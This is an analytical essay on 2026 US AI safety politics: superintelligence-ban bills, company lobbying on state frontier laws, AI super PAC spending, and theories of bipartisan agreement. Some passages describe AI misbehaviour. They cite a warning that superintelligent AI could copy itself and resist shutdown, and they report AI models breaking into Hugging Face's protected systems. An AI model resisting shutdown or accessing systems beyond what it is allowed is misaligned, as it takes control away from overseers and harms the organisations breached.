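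Sanders had tried a less direct route in March 2026 with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Their bill would stop the construction of data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents it as a pause on AI development for the safety of humanity. A halt to construction is much easier to check than a ban on superintelligence, but it would also stop data centres unrelated to frontier models.

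Some progressives have since proposed narrower bans. In November, Reason reported that Casar wanted the next Congress to prioritise a ban on recursive self-improvement. Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would forbid AI that improves itself until the government puts safeguards in place, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). These proposals would restrict a method of development, so officials wouldn't have to judge whether a system is smarter than people. Officials would still have to decide how much AI help counts as self-improvement, since AI already writes much of the developers' code.

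### Republicans who want a halt, and Republicans who can vote for one

The best-known conservatives who have called for a halt don't hold office. Bannon hosts a show, Beck runs a media business, and Denham left Congress in 2019. Bannon still has influence with Republican voters, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that he and Sanders have both campaigned against data centres.

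The Republicans in Congress who worry about powerful AI have chosen measures aimed at particular systems or companies. Nathaniel Moran's kill switch bill would apply only in an emergency, and Josh Hawley's testing bill would let a company release a model after taking part in government tests. Celeste Maloy has come closest to sponsoring a halt, because officials could use the growth limits in her draft SAFE AI Act to do most of what the narrower Democratic bans are meant to do.

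President Trump has made a ban harder for Republicans to support. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, he told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and he opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so in his terms a ban on superintelligence sounds like a ban on AI.

Even AI safety advocates on the right have been cautious. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI signed the Pro-Human Declaration, which calls for a ban on superintelligence. When asked about Sanders and Casar's bill, he told Roll Call that they "deserve credit" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Signing the declaration did not commit him to supporting the bill, because the declaration's ban is conditional and does not include a pause at 10^25 operations.

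Democrats are also divided over the ban. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reports that progressives want potential Democratic presidential candidates to make it a top priority. But other Democrats, such as George Whitesides, reject a ban on AI. If the sponsors reintroduce their bill in the next Congress, they will still need Republican votes in the Senate.

### The arguments for and against a ban

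Supporters argue that superintelligence would be unlike any other technology because people might get only one chance to control it. Regulators normally learn from accidents and tighten the rules, but that doesn't work if the first serious accident is irreversible. Sobel told the House of Commons that superintelligent AI would be "an entity in its own right", able to improve and copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. Someone who thinks this is even fairly likely has good reason to prefer a ban to tests, which might miss the danger.

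Many people in the technology industry and the US government have called such worries unwarranted and warned that pauses hurt innovation and economic growth, The Star reported. Others accept that the danger is serious but would rather start with mandatory standards, as did most respondents in the AI Policy Institute's June poll. Standards could reduce nearer risks immediately, and a ban on superintelligence would not cover dangerous models that fall short of it. The Sanders–Casar bill tries to cover those models with its pause and charters, which are also its most expensive parts for the industry.

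The pause is easier to verify than the ban. A training run above 10^25 operations needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could look for large data centres and ask what they are used for. Nobody can measure a model's intelligence before it exists, so tests could identify a superintelligence only after a developer had built it. The sponsors apparently expect this could happen, since their new agency would "supervise the destruction" of any such system, but that might be too late if the system could copy itself. The ban therefore depends on stopping projects early, using computing power or precursor traits as warning signs, and both could miss a system built efficiently or in secret.

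Another objection concerns China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. The bill's timing supports their objection, because the American pause would begin immediately, while the State Department was still pursuing an agreement. Supporters can answer that winning a race to build something uncontrollable would not help the United States. That reply is strong for superintelligence itself but much weaker for the pause, which would also stop advanced systems that people can control and that have military and commercial value.

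An international deal would remove most of this objection, if each country could check that the other was complying. Sanders urged Trump to discuss limits with Xi Jinping during Xi's visit to Washington that week, and Khanna asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Steinhauser had also called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between the two leaders. Inspections have support from people who disagree about a ban, and governments could begin them before deciding on one.

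The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is somewhat weaker than it was in 2023. Congress and the states have passed more rules on deepfakes and children than on catastrophic risk, so the debate about catastrophe has not stopped them from acting on present harms. The claim still has some basis, because legislators have limited time and a company may prefer a debate about hypothetical machines to one about its chatbot. Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that governments should confront both kinds of risk, and the Pro-Human Declaration addresses both. Its signers include Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation, who is better known for criticising corporate surveillance than for predicting catastrophe.

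### Why signing is easier, and what letters can do

Signers of the 2025 statement didn't have to decide what counts as superintelligence, who would enforce the ban or what to do if China refused to join. A legislator voting on a bill has to accept one answer to each question, even ones that some supporters of the general idea dislike. The vote also stays on the legislator's record at the next election, while a former national security adviser or a prince who signs a statement takes a smaller risk, mainly to their reputation.

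A company leader's signature can also commit the company to less than it seems to. The heads of three leading labs endorsed the sentence on extinction and kept building more powerful models. Still, campaigners could later quote their endorsements. ControlAI opens its British statement by reminding lawmakers that chief executives of leading AI companies have called the risk of extinction a global priority. A member of Parliament who signs it can rely on the industry's warning without claiming technical expertise.

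Bills have also cited the letters. The findings in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) begin with warnings from experts and industry leaders, then cite both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement. Findings aren't binding, but they give sponsors a public justification that doesn't depend on their own judgement of the science.

Perhaps the most practical result of these calls is that groups that rarely cooperate learn whom to contact. The Institute for Family Studies, Common Cause and Public Citizen all endorsed the Pro-Human Declaration in 2026, then signed the September letter to Senate leaders. Legislators could write that letter's requests into a bill much more easily than a ban. The "Right to Warn" letter from AI company insiders had a similarly limited aim, and the whistleblower bill that followed it had Republican and Democratic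 sponsors from the start.

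## How have AI companies and campaign money affected these coalitions?

AI companies have probably made state safety laws both weaker and easier to pass. OpenAI opposed California's first frontier bill and helped shape the milder laws that followed, then joined Anthropic in supporting the Illinois law, including its audits. Campaign money is harder to connect to any result. Two rival networks spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections. Most of the candidates they supported, from both parties, were likely to win anyway, and the winner of the networks' most expensive race said he would not be guided by either side.

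### Where the companies stood

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener replied that the bill asked large labs "to do what they've already committed to doing" (PYMNTS, *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*). In March 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration for relief from "overly burdensome state laws" (Fortune, 2025).

That August, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer sent Governor Newsom a letter that didn't name the bill. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law contains only a narrow version of this idea, which lets the state accept a federal standard for incident reports.

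By September 2026, Lehane (2026) had written in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, says in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* that the company worked to weaken California's SB 53 and pressed Governor Hochul to bring New York's RAISE Act closer to it. Both accounts can be true, because a company can push for amendments to a bill and then endorse the amended version.

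Anthropic gave SB 1047 tentative support after Wiener amended it, and later endorsed SB 53. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic says it was the first lab to support SB 315. By July 2026, Anthropic (2026) was arguing that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that governments need a way to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

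It is harder to tell where Google, Meta, Microsoft and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz stand on individual bills. Microsoft and Meta wanted Congress in 2025 to preempt state laws, and Andreessen Horowitz's founders fund a campaign network with the same aim. Chamber of Progress, a trade group that lists Google and Andreessen Horowitz as partners, objected to SB 315 in a letter, but that is weak evidence of any one partner's position.

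Other trade groups opposed the Illinois audits. TechNet objected in committee. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) testified for NetChoice that the audits created "an impossible compliance obligation on an unrealistic timeline". After the bill passed, the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Governor Pritzker for a veto in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026).

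Two of the companies that the law would regulate most heavily, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported it, while groups representing many other technology companies did not. OpenAI and Anthropic already had to follow California's law, so little was new to them except the audits. A trade group also has to consider members that the law might cover later and the possibility that other states will copy the clause. The split probably helped the bill with pro-business legislators, who could vote for it without opposing the whole industry.

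### Building a national standard from matching state laws

Under OpenAI's "reverse federalism," several large states first pass nearly identical laws, so that developers follow the same rules almost everywhere. Congress can then turn those rules into a national law. Lehane told Politico that California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate AI anyway, so the only question was "what kind" of regulation they would choose.

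Lehane took the idea from data privacy. Industry lobbyists got near-identical privacy laws through many state legislatures while Congress passed nothing. Privacy advocates widely regarded those laws as giveaways to industry because people couldn't sue over violations. People can't sue under the three frontier AI laws either because, as MultiState notes, only a state's attorney general can enforce them.

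In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) said the matching laws should include a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits. He warned against "policy creep" beyond that list and said states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Two months later he endorsed four more California bills, including one to designate organisations that can assess AI risks. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills and said it had changed its position because of the recent jump in capabilities.

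The strategy limits state authority less than the 2025 moratorium, since it lets states act first. But a much stricter law in one large state could end the uniformity, so OpenAI still wants Congress to act. Its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would codify the three state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Democrats control all three states, and Lehane suggested that laws in Republican states might emphasise children's safety more. That could win votes there but would make the laws less uniform.

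### Two campaign networks

Much of the campaign money came through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't coordinate their spending with candidates. The two main AI-focused networks, Leading the Future and Public First, each have one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

The amounts below come from federal filings compiled in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*. The Public First figures stop before the general election.

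| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main demand | One federal framework that overrides state AI laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million together | The nonprofit Public First Action; Anthropic's chief executive and staff, $3.2 million |
| Total spent | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
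| Supporting Democrats | $10.6 million | $15.6 million |
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | $6.5 million |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2 million | None |
| Opposing Republicans | None | $0.8 million |

The networks claimed to have raised much more. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). But the lead committee's filing for that period, Leading the Future (2026), shows $50.1 million in contributions. The difference may include pledges and money for an affiliated nonprofit. A large announced total could still worry a legislator before the network spends any of it.

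OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company has given nothing to any super PAC and that the Brockmans' gifts are personal. Company and personal gifts are legally distinct, but that may not much reassure a legislator whom the network attacks.

The networks' policies are closer to each other than their advertisements suggest. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, told CNBC that preempting state laws would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future denied that his group opposes state laws and cited its support for the final RAISE Act.

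Some of Public First's money supported Republicans who sponsor measures described earlier. It spent almost $1 million supporting Celeste Maloy of Utah, who later helped write the SAFE AI Act. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) also reports spending of about $250,000 to support Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, a sponsor of the MATCH Act. Campaign groups look for candidates who already agree with them, so this doesn't show that the money bought either position. But the spending gives other Republicans reason to think that supporting AI safety could bring them help in a primary.

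### The race against Alex Bores

More than a third of the two networks' recorded spending went to one race, the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, and Public First spent $13.2 million supporting him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a higher total because it counts other groups that supported Bores.

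Leading the Future opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter version of the RAISE Act than Hochul signed. The winner, Micah Lasher, was not much better from the network's point of view. He had co-sponsored the act and supported a moratorium on data centre construction, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). On election night he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

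Calvin thinks the attacks helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before they began and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. That is plausible, but Public First's support began to matter in the same campaign, so nobody can separate the effect of sympathy for Bores from the effect of the advertising. Lasher was the expected winner and also had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor.

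Adam Kovacevich, founder of Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future warns them that they will become a target if they write AI rules without the industry's input, and Public First promises to defend those who write such rules. On the same day as the New York primary, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia won his race for the state Senate after openly criticising AI super PACs and the White House. He said he would keep working on AI policy.

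### What the results say about money

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and one had lost. Every candidate Public First supported except Bores had won. These win rates may overstate the networks' influence, because a network can achieve a high rate by choosing candidates who were going to win anyway.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied, won all 74 races in which they were favourites but 10 of the 18 that were competitive. The AI networks avoided contested general election races even more than Fairshake did. In late October, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to such races.

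Leading the Future made its largest general election bet in South Carolina, where it spent about $5 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican, for a Senate seat. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) also reports that in the closest races, most Republicans supported by either side lost. Democrats did well nationally in 2026, so those losses are weak evidence of how voters judged the candidates' views on AI safety or whether the advertisements worked.

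Most voters also had other priorities. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI rose faster in importance than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. An AI company can also pay for advertisements about other issues, which makes it even harder to infer voters' views on AI policy from an election result.

The stronger argument that money matters is that it may frighten legislators, regardless of how often the candidates it backs win. Fairshake spent about $200 million in the 2024 elections, and Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency. Legislators may have acted partly out of fear of Fairshake, and AI money could have a similar effect. Election filings and roll calls would not show that a member had decided against sponsoring a bill. However, members of both parties introduced more bills on frontier AI after the New York primary, including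 the FRONTIER and AI Kill Switch Acts. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but Leading the Future still has just over $20 million to spend.

### Who pays for the groups that recruit across camps

Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads both Public First Action and Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that gave Republicans a fact sheet on chip exports and published the September letter to Senate leaders. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads Public First's Republican arm. Having leaders from both parties helps these groups get meetings with both, but legislators can't tell from the leadership who funds the groups.

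Public First Action's only disclosed donor is Anthropic, which gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic bars the group from using that money to influence elections. The restriction matters, but its effect is limited because Anthropic's gifts can pay for the group's educational work, which leaves more of the other donors' money for campaigns.

Most of those other donors are anonymous. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million had passed from undisclosed donors through the nonprofit to super PACs. Nearly $10 million more went to the network's Democratic arm in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). This is legal and fairly common. It is still awkward for a group whose main demand is that AI companies be more transparent,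 especially since Leading the Future's super PACs name their donors. (Leading the Future has an affiliated nonprofit with undisclosed donors too, but doesn't use it as the main channel for election money.)

The wider charge is that rich people who fear an AI catastrophe are buying influence that their ideas would not win on merit. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made a version of this charge by implying that Elon Musk secretly funded Encode. Calvin, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed during the debate over SB 53, called this a pretext for intimidating critics.

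Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who gave Public First $500,000, told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the industry's political spending. But by late June, groups favouring stronger rules had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, compared with $22 million by groups favouring lighter ones. The safety donors' spending is easier to defend on the grounds that large majorities of voters in both parties already support testing and mandatory standards. Donors didn't create most of that agreement, though their money may well influence which dangers and bills get Congress's attention.

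### Do companies write rules that suit them?

Thomas Massie complained about companies writing their own rules in reply to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had promised to campaign for strong AI laws. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it", Massie wrote, according to Newsweek. From the left, an opinion article in Common Dreams similarly warned Democrats against letting "a handful of billionaires write the rules". Massie wants a president and cabinet secretaries to break the industry's hold, while the article calls on Democrats to take up the issue, so their shared suspicion doesn't lead to a bill they both support.

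The charge could mean that a large company wants heavy rules its smaller competitors can't afford to follow, or nearly the opposite, that it wants light rules that let it tell the public the government is in control. The state frontier laws show little sign of the first, because their revenue test exempts small companies from the main duties. Lehane likewise asks Congress to limit federal duties to a few well-resourced labs. He adds that the labs now largely set their own safety rules, so public standards would take power away from them.

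There is stronger evidence that AI companies helped keep the rules light. Politico reported that California's and New York's laws largely reflect OpenAI's preferences after substantial input from its lobbyists. Lehane said they had particular success through the governors' offices. Hochul's negotiations over the final text, for example, led to lower fines in New York's law. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had "an outsized seat at this table", and business groups were also pressing for concessions.

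Since then both companies have asked for more than these laws require. Anthropic wants government to be able to block releases, which could include its own. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI wants developers to have to notify an organisation when their models breach its security and gain access to protected systems or confidential information. Existing state laws require developers to report incidents to government agencies, but not to the victims. A company that wanted only the appearance of regulation would have little reason to propose this change. But OpenAI made the request after its models had broken into Hugging Face, when new rules were already likely and it had good reason to help write them.

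## Which explanations of cross-party agreement fit the record?

No explanation fits the whole record, but two fit better than the rest. A measure tends to win votes from both parties when it places little burden on organised interests, and when President Trump has not clearly opposed it. Each explanation conflicts with at least one important comparison. Illinois Republicans, for example, voted for a stricter law than the one most Republican senators in California had probably opposed, even though Trump had by then come out against state AI rules. AI is becoming more of a party issue in Congress, but the evidence on whether the same is happening among voters is mixed.

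### Six explanations and what they predict

People can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The legal scholar Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, called this an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, people can support the same endangered species law out of a duty to nature, because the species keep ecosystems stable, or because an obscure species may yield a medicine. Sunstein was thinking mainly of judges, who have many cases to decide and must go on working together, but he thought the idea also applied to democratic politics. If this idea explains the AI record, support should be broadest for concrete measures that leave their purpose open, and should shrink when a bill's text forces supporters to choose between purposes.

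Sunstein also described the reverse, in which people accept a general principle, such as racial equality, but disagree about particular cases, such as affirmative action. The 2025 statement on superintelligence followed this pattern. Conservatives signed it, but no Republican in Congress sponsored the bill that turned a similar principle into a ban with prison terms. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, added that people who disagree on an abstraction move to something more particular. Elizabeth Warren did this at the chip hearing when she asked Republicans to oppose arming China's military, whatever they thought of AI regulation.

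Moral campaigners sometimes have allies who stand to make money. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Yandle used the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, like the laws because they close legal competitors. Yandle had reviewed regulations for the government and was surprised to find that companies sometimes feared he would get rid of costly rules. His theory predicts that AI rules will advance when some firms gain from them, usually at a rival's expense.

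A later paper on the same theory, *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), found that which moral arguments win can vary dramatically between administrations. That fits AI policy under Trump, where advocates lobbying Republicans have often talked about China, children and states' rights instead of extinction.

On a new issue, legislators may not yet know which side their party is on. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied this stage of AI policy in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They surveyed 129 state legislators around the start of 2022 and examined four cases from Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identify four things that can make an issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy field a bill falls under.

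Two Colorado bills illustrate the importance of the policy field. A bill on insurers' use of AI revived an old argument about regulating insurance, and the vote split along party lines. A year later, the vote on a facial recognition bill did not split that way, even though policing usually divides the parties. Its sponsors had combined rules for the police with rules for schools. If cross-party agreement on AI exists because party leaders have not yet signaled their positions, it should appear early and fade as they do.

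Jacobson and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may accept a light rule because it imposes little burden and implies that the use of AI it covers is acceptable, while Democrats may accept it as a step toward stronger rules. The two parties would then fight over the next bill.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that a new law usually needs a problem that has people's attention, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood, all at once. A disaster or a change of government can briefly bring these together, creating what he called a policy window. Solender makes a similar point about Congress, which passed major bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns in the two years after the Capitol attack of January 2021, while the COVID-19 pandemic was still recent. If policy windows explain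 the AI record, bills should advance soon after a shock, and those that already exist by then should benefit most.

Camps may also unite against a shared opponent, most obviously large technology companies. If so, support should be greatest for measures that those companies oppose. But distrust of the companies can hurt a safety bill when they are the ones warning about AI's risks. *'I'm not buying it'* (Raw Story, September 2026) reported that some Republicans in Congress distrusted the largest AI companies so much that they dismissed the industry's warnings as a money grab.

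Finally, a bill may pass because nobody powerful opposes it. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that when a rule's costs fall on one industry and its benefits are spread across the public, the industry has much more reason to organise than the public does. Agreement should therefore be easiest when no organised group has much to lose.

### Four comparisons

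Each comparison below pairs two similar votes or bills that had different results. An explanation gains support if it predicts the difference and loses support if it predicts the opposite.

| Explanation | SB 53, May and September 2025 | California and Illinois | Chip controls, 2025 and 2026 | Contractor and AI whistleblower bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different reasons for one measure | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
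| Moral advocates allied with firms that gain | Neutral | Supported | Weakened | Neutral |
| No cue from party leaders | Weakly supported | Weakened | Supported | Neutral |
| A shock | Neutral | Weakly supported | Weakly supported | Weakened |
| A shared opponent | Weakened | Weakened | Weakly supported | Weakened |
| Low cost to organised interests | Supported | Mixed | Weakened | Supported |

Sunstein's idea doesn't distinguish between the measures in any pair, because people could support both for different reasons. National-security hawks, critics of corporate power and AI safety advocates each had reasons to want chip controls in 2025, when the controls failed, and those reasons were the same in 2026. The idea explains the moratorium better. Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn's compromise collapsed over the phrase "undue or disproportionate burden", which raised the question of how much states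 could ask of AI companies. So differing reasons probably help form most broad coalitions, but they aren't enough to pass a bill.

#### SB 53 before and after the disclosure duties

All ten Republicans in California's Senate backed SB 53 in May 2025. Scott Wiener then added requirements for safety plans and incident reports, and in September probably eight of the ten opposed the bill. This shift is what one would expect if bills win cross-party support because they cost businesses little, since the new requirements gave business groups a reason to oppose it.

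The timing doesn't fit this explanation well, though, because opposition grew while amendments were making the bill cheaper to comply with. The bill's cost may have mattered less than whether organised groups had had time to mobilise against it.

A lack of party cues may also help explain the early agreement. The US Senate fought over the moratorium between the two California votes, so by September a vote for a state AI law could look like taking sides in a national dispute. The shared-opponent explanation fits the record poorly, because the duties fell mainly on the largest AI companies, yet dislike of those companies did not keep Republicans' support.

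The votes also had different consequences. The May vote only sent the bill to the other chamber, while the September vote sent it to the governor. Some Republicans may have been willing to advance a bill they never wanted to become law.

#### Republicans in California and Illinois

Illinois is the hardest case for most of these explanations. Its law is stricter than California's, yet most of its Republican senators voted for it and nobody in the House voted against it. If strictness drove Republicans away, more of them would have opposed the law. Low cost can explain the result only if it means the added cost to companies already obeying California's law. That added cost was small except for the audits.

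The votes in California and Illinois count against the explanation that Republicans support AI safety bills because party leaders have not signaled a position. Trump signed his order against state AI laws after California voted but before Illinois did, and by the time Illinois voted, the White House had also opposed a Republican frontier AI bill in Utah. If the explanation were right, more Republicans should have voted no in Illinois than in California, but fewer did. The Utah bill failed, so Trump's opposition may matter mainly where Republican votes decide the outcome.

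Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory fits this case better. OpenAI and Anthropic testified for the Illinois bill, and both benefit when state laws match. But they fit the bootlegger role poorly, because they accepted new duties themselves and gained uniform rules rather than a rival's customers. Their support also weakens the shared-opponent explanation, since Republicans were more willing to vote for the law that two of the biggest AI companies supported.

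The shock of a new model's abilities may also have contributed to cross-party support in Illinois, where legislators voted the month after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. But most Republicans in the New York Senate voted for the original RAISE Act in June 2025, ten months before Mythos, so they didn't need such a shock to support a frontier safety bill.

Republican leaders in Illinois also helped rewrite the audit clause. Legislators who have fixed what they see as a bill's worst feature can take credit for the result. None of the six explanations covers this, and it could be as important as any of them.

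#### Chip controls in 2025 and 2026

Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill in 2025. A year later, its leaders agreed to add three other chip bills, including a temporary ban on selling Blackwell chips to China. The ban goes further than GAIN, which weakens the low-cost explanation. The comparison also weakens Yandle's explanation, because GAIN failed even though it had natural bootleggers in American cloud companies and AI developers, which would have got scarce chips before their Chinese rivals.

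Cues from Trump and the White House explain more. The White House supported Nvidia's campaign against GAIN, but Trump has not clearly opposed the 2026 bills. The cue was favourable for the Chip Security Act. Legis1, a political data service, notes that the administration recommended verifying the location of advanced chips in July 2025. Republicans could therefore present the bill as Trump's policy, and it had 17 Republican and 13 Democratic backers after its unanimous committee vote.

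Legis1 also thought the bill had avoided serious corporate opposition. By September, trade groups were lobbying to keep it out of the defence bill, but congressional leaders agreed to include it. Organised opposition can therefore lose when leaders of both parties want a measure.

The inquiry into Nvidia's customers looks like one of Kingdon's policy windows, since the bills were already written when it began. It can help explain Tim Scott's late approval, but the bills had won most of their support before the inquiry. The inquiry also made Nvidia a more attractive opponent, so its effect as a shock cannot be separated from the effect of having a common enemy.

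The sponsors also softened two of the bills and had another year to build support. The difference between the years could still disappear, because Congress had not passed the new defence bill by 5 December.

#### Two whistleblower bills

The Senate passed the contractor whistleblower bill by unanimous consent in May 2026, when the AI Whistleblower Protection Act had been in committee for a year. If the parties agree more easily on bills that impose little burden, we would expect this difference, because only the AI bill creates a new right against private employers. But neither party has shown any public sign of opposing the AI bill, so this burden may not explain the delay.

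The shared-opponent explanation predicts the opposite result, since AI companies attract far more public anger than federal contractors do. Shocks also did little for the AI bill. According to LaCasse, the September talks between Amy Klobuchar, Cruz and John Thune were largely motivated by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned about self-improving models. The senators negotiated a different bill, even though Klobuchar was already sponsoring a whistleblower bill and an insider's warning seems a natural occasion to pass one.

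Control of the schedule is probably a better explanation than any of the six. Thune, who as majority leader decides what reaches the Senate floor, asked the Senate to pass the contractor bill. Nobody with similar power has done the same for the AI bill, which went to a committee its main sponsor doesn't chair. Jacobson and colleagues' point about policy fields is relevant even without a party conflict, because treating AI whistleblowing as an employment issue determined which committee got the bill.

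### What these comparisons can't settle

Four comparisons are too few to choose between six explanations, especially since several things changed at once in each comparison. The explanations also overlap. Nvidia and the White House both worked against GAIN, so the president's position may have resulted from the costs to industry. A shock can create a common enemy, and party leaders help decide whether the public treats an event as a shock.

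Recorded votes are also a biased sample, since most bills never get one. Similarly, Jacobson and colleagues studied only laws that had passed, and they acknowledge that they couldn't observe cases in which partisanship stopped a bill. Fewer than 2% of the 7,355 legislators they invited took part in their survey, and those who did may have been the most interested in AI.

Fast procedures make the bias worse. Suppose members introduce 100 AI bills and only ten have wide support in both parties. If House leaders suspend the rules for those ten and leave the rest in committee, the record will contain ten lopsided votes and no trace of the disagreement over the other 90. The House used this procedure for its 369–22 vote on remote access to chips. Unanimous consent in the Senate is even more selective, so every bill that passes this way looks uncontroversial.

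Speeches are an imperfect guide to motives, because a Republican who has worried about China for years may say the same thing as one who only wants a safe reason to vote yes.

A better study would follow every AI bill introduced in several states, including those that never got a hearing. Researchers could also ask legislators to choose between hypothetical bills that vary in cost, sponsorship and presidential support. This method, which Lundgren and Tallberg used with voters, would separate causes that usually occur together in real politics.

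### How climate and COVID-19 came to divide the parties

A lopsided early vote does not guarantee lasting agreement. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that left out developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Senators with very different views on climate change could support the resolution, which required nothing of American companies. In 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 to pass a bill capping greenhouse gas emissions, with only eight Republicans in favour.

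The Senate's 99–1 vote on state AI laws resembles the 1997 vote more than the 2009 one, because it too imposed no new duty on anyone.

The parties divided much faster over COVID-19. In March 2020, the Senate passed a relief package of about $2 trillion 96 to 0. Within months, Republicans and Democrats were fighting over masks, school closures and how soon to reopen businesses, and Trump was pressing states to reopen. The relief package gave people money, while the measures that divided the parties restricted what people could do.

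Both histories fit the explanation that cross-party agreement lasts while a measure demands little of people and party leaders have not taken opposing positions. Agreement broke down as the demands grew and the leaders split. A frontier safety law applies to a few companies, whereas masks affected nearly everyone and a cap on emissions would have raised costs for drivers and coal miners. Voters therefore have less personal reason to resent an audit of OpenAI. That could change if safety rules started to delay products voters use, or if voters came to see the rules as helping China.

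### Is AI becoming a party issue?

Trump gave Republicans his clearest cue about AI on 14 September 2026. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), he grouped fears about AI with climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He accused Democrats of stoking the panic and said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

Many Republican politicians disagreed. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). But telling a reporter this is much easier than voting for a bill, and the Senate talks had stalled by the end of the month.

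Republican voters had not obviously adopted Trump's view in the first two days either. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, found that 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats put safety ahead of innovation. Among Republicans, 40% approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, while 77% approved of his performance as president. But only 18% disapproved of his AI policy, and 42% weren't sure. The undecided could move toward his position if he keeps repeating it.

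It is hard to tell whether the gap between the parties has grown since then, because the survey questions differ too much. In an earlier survey described in Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict government regulation of AI, a gap of 12 points. In late September, AP and NORC found a 22-point gap on whether AI was developing too fast.

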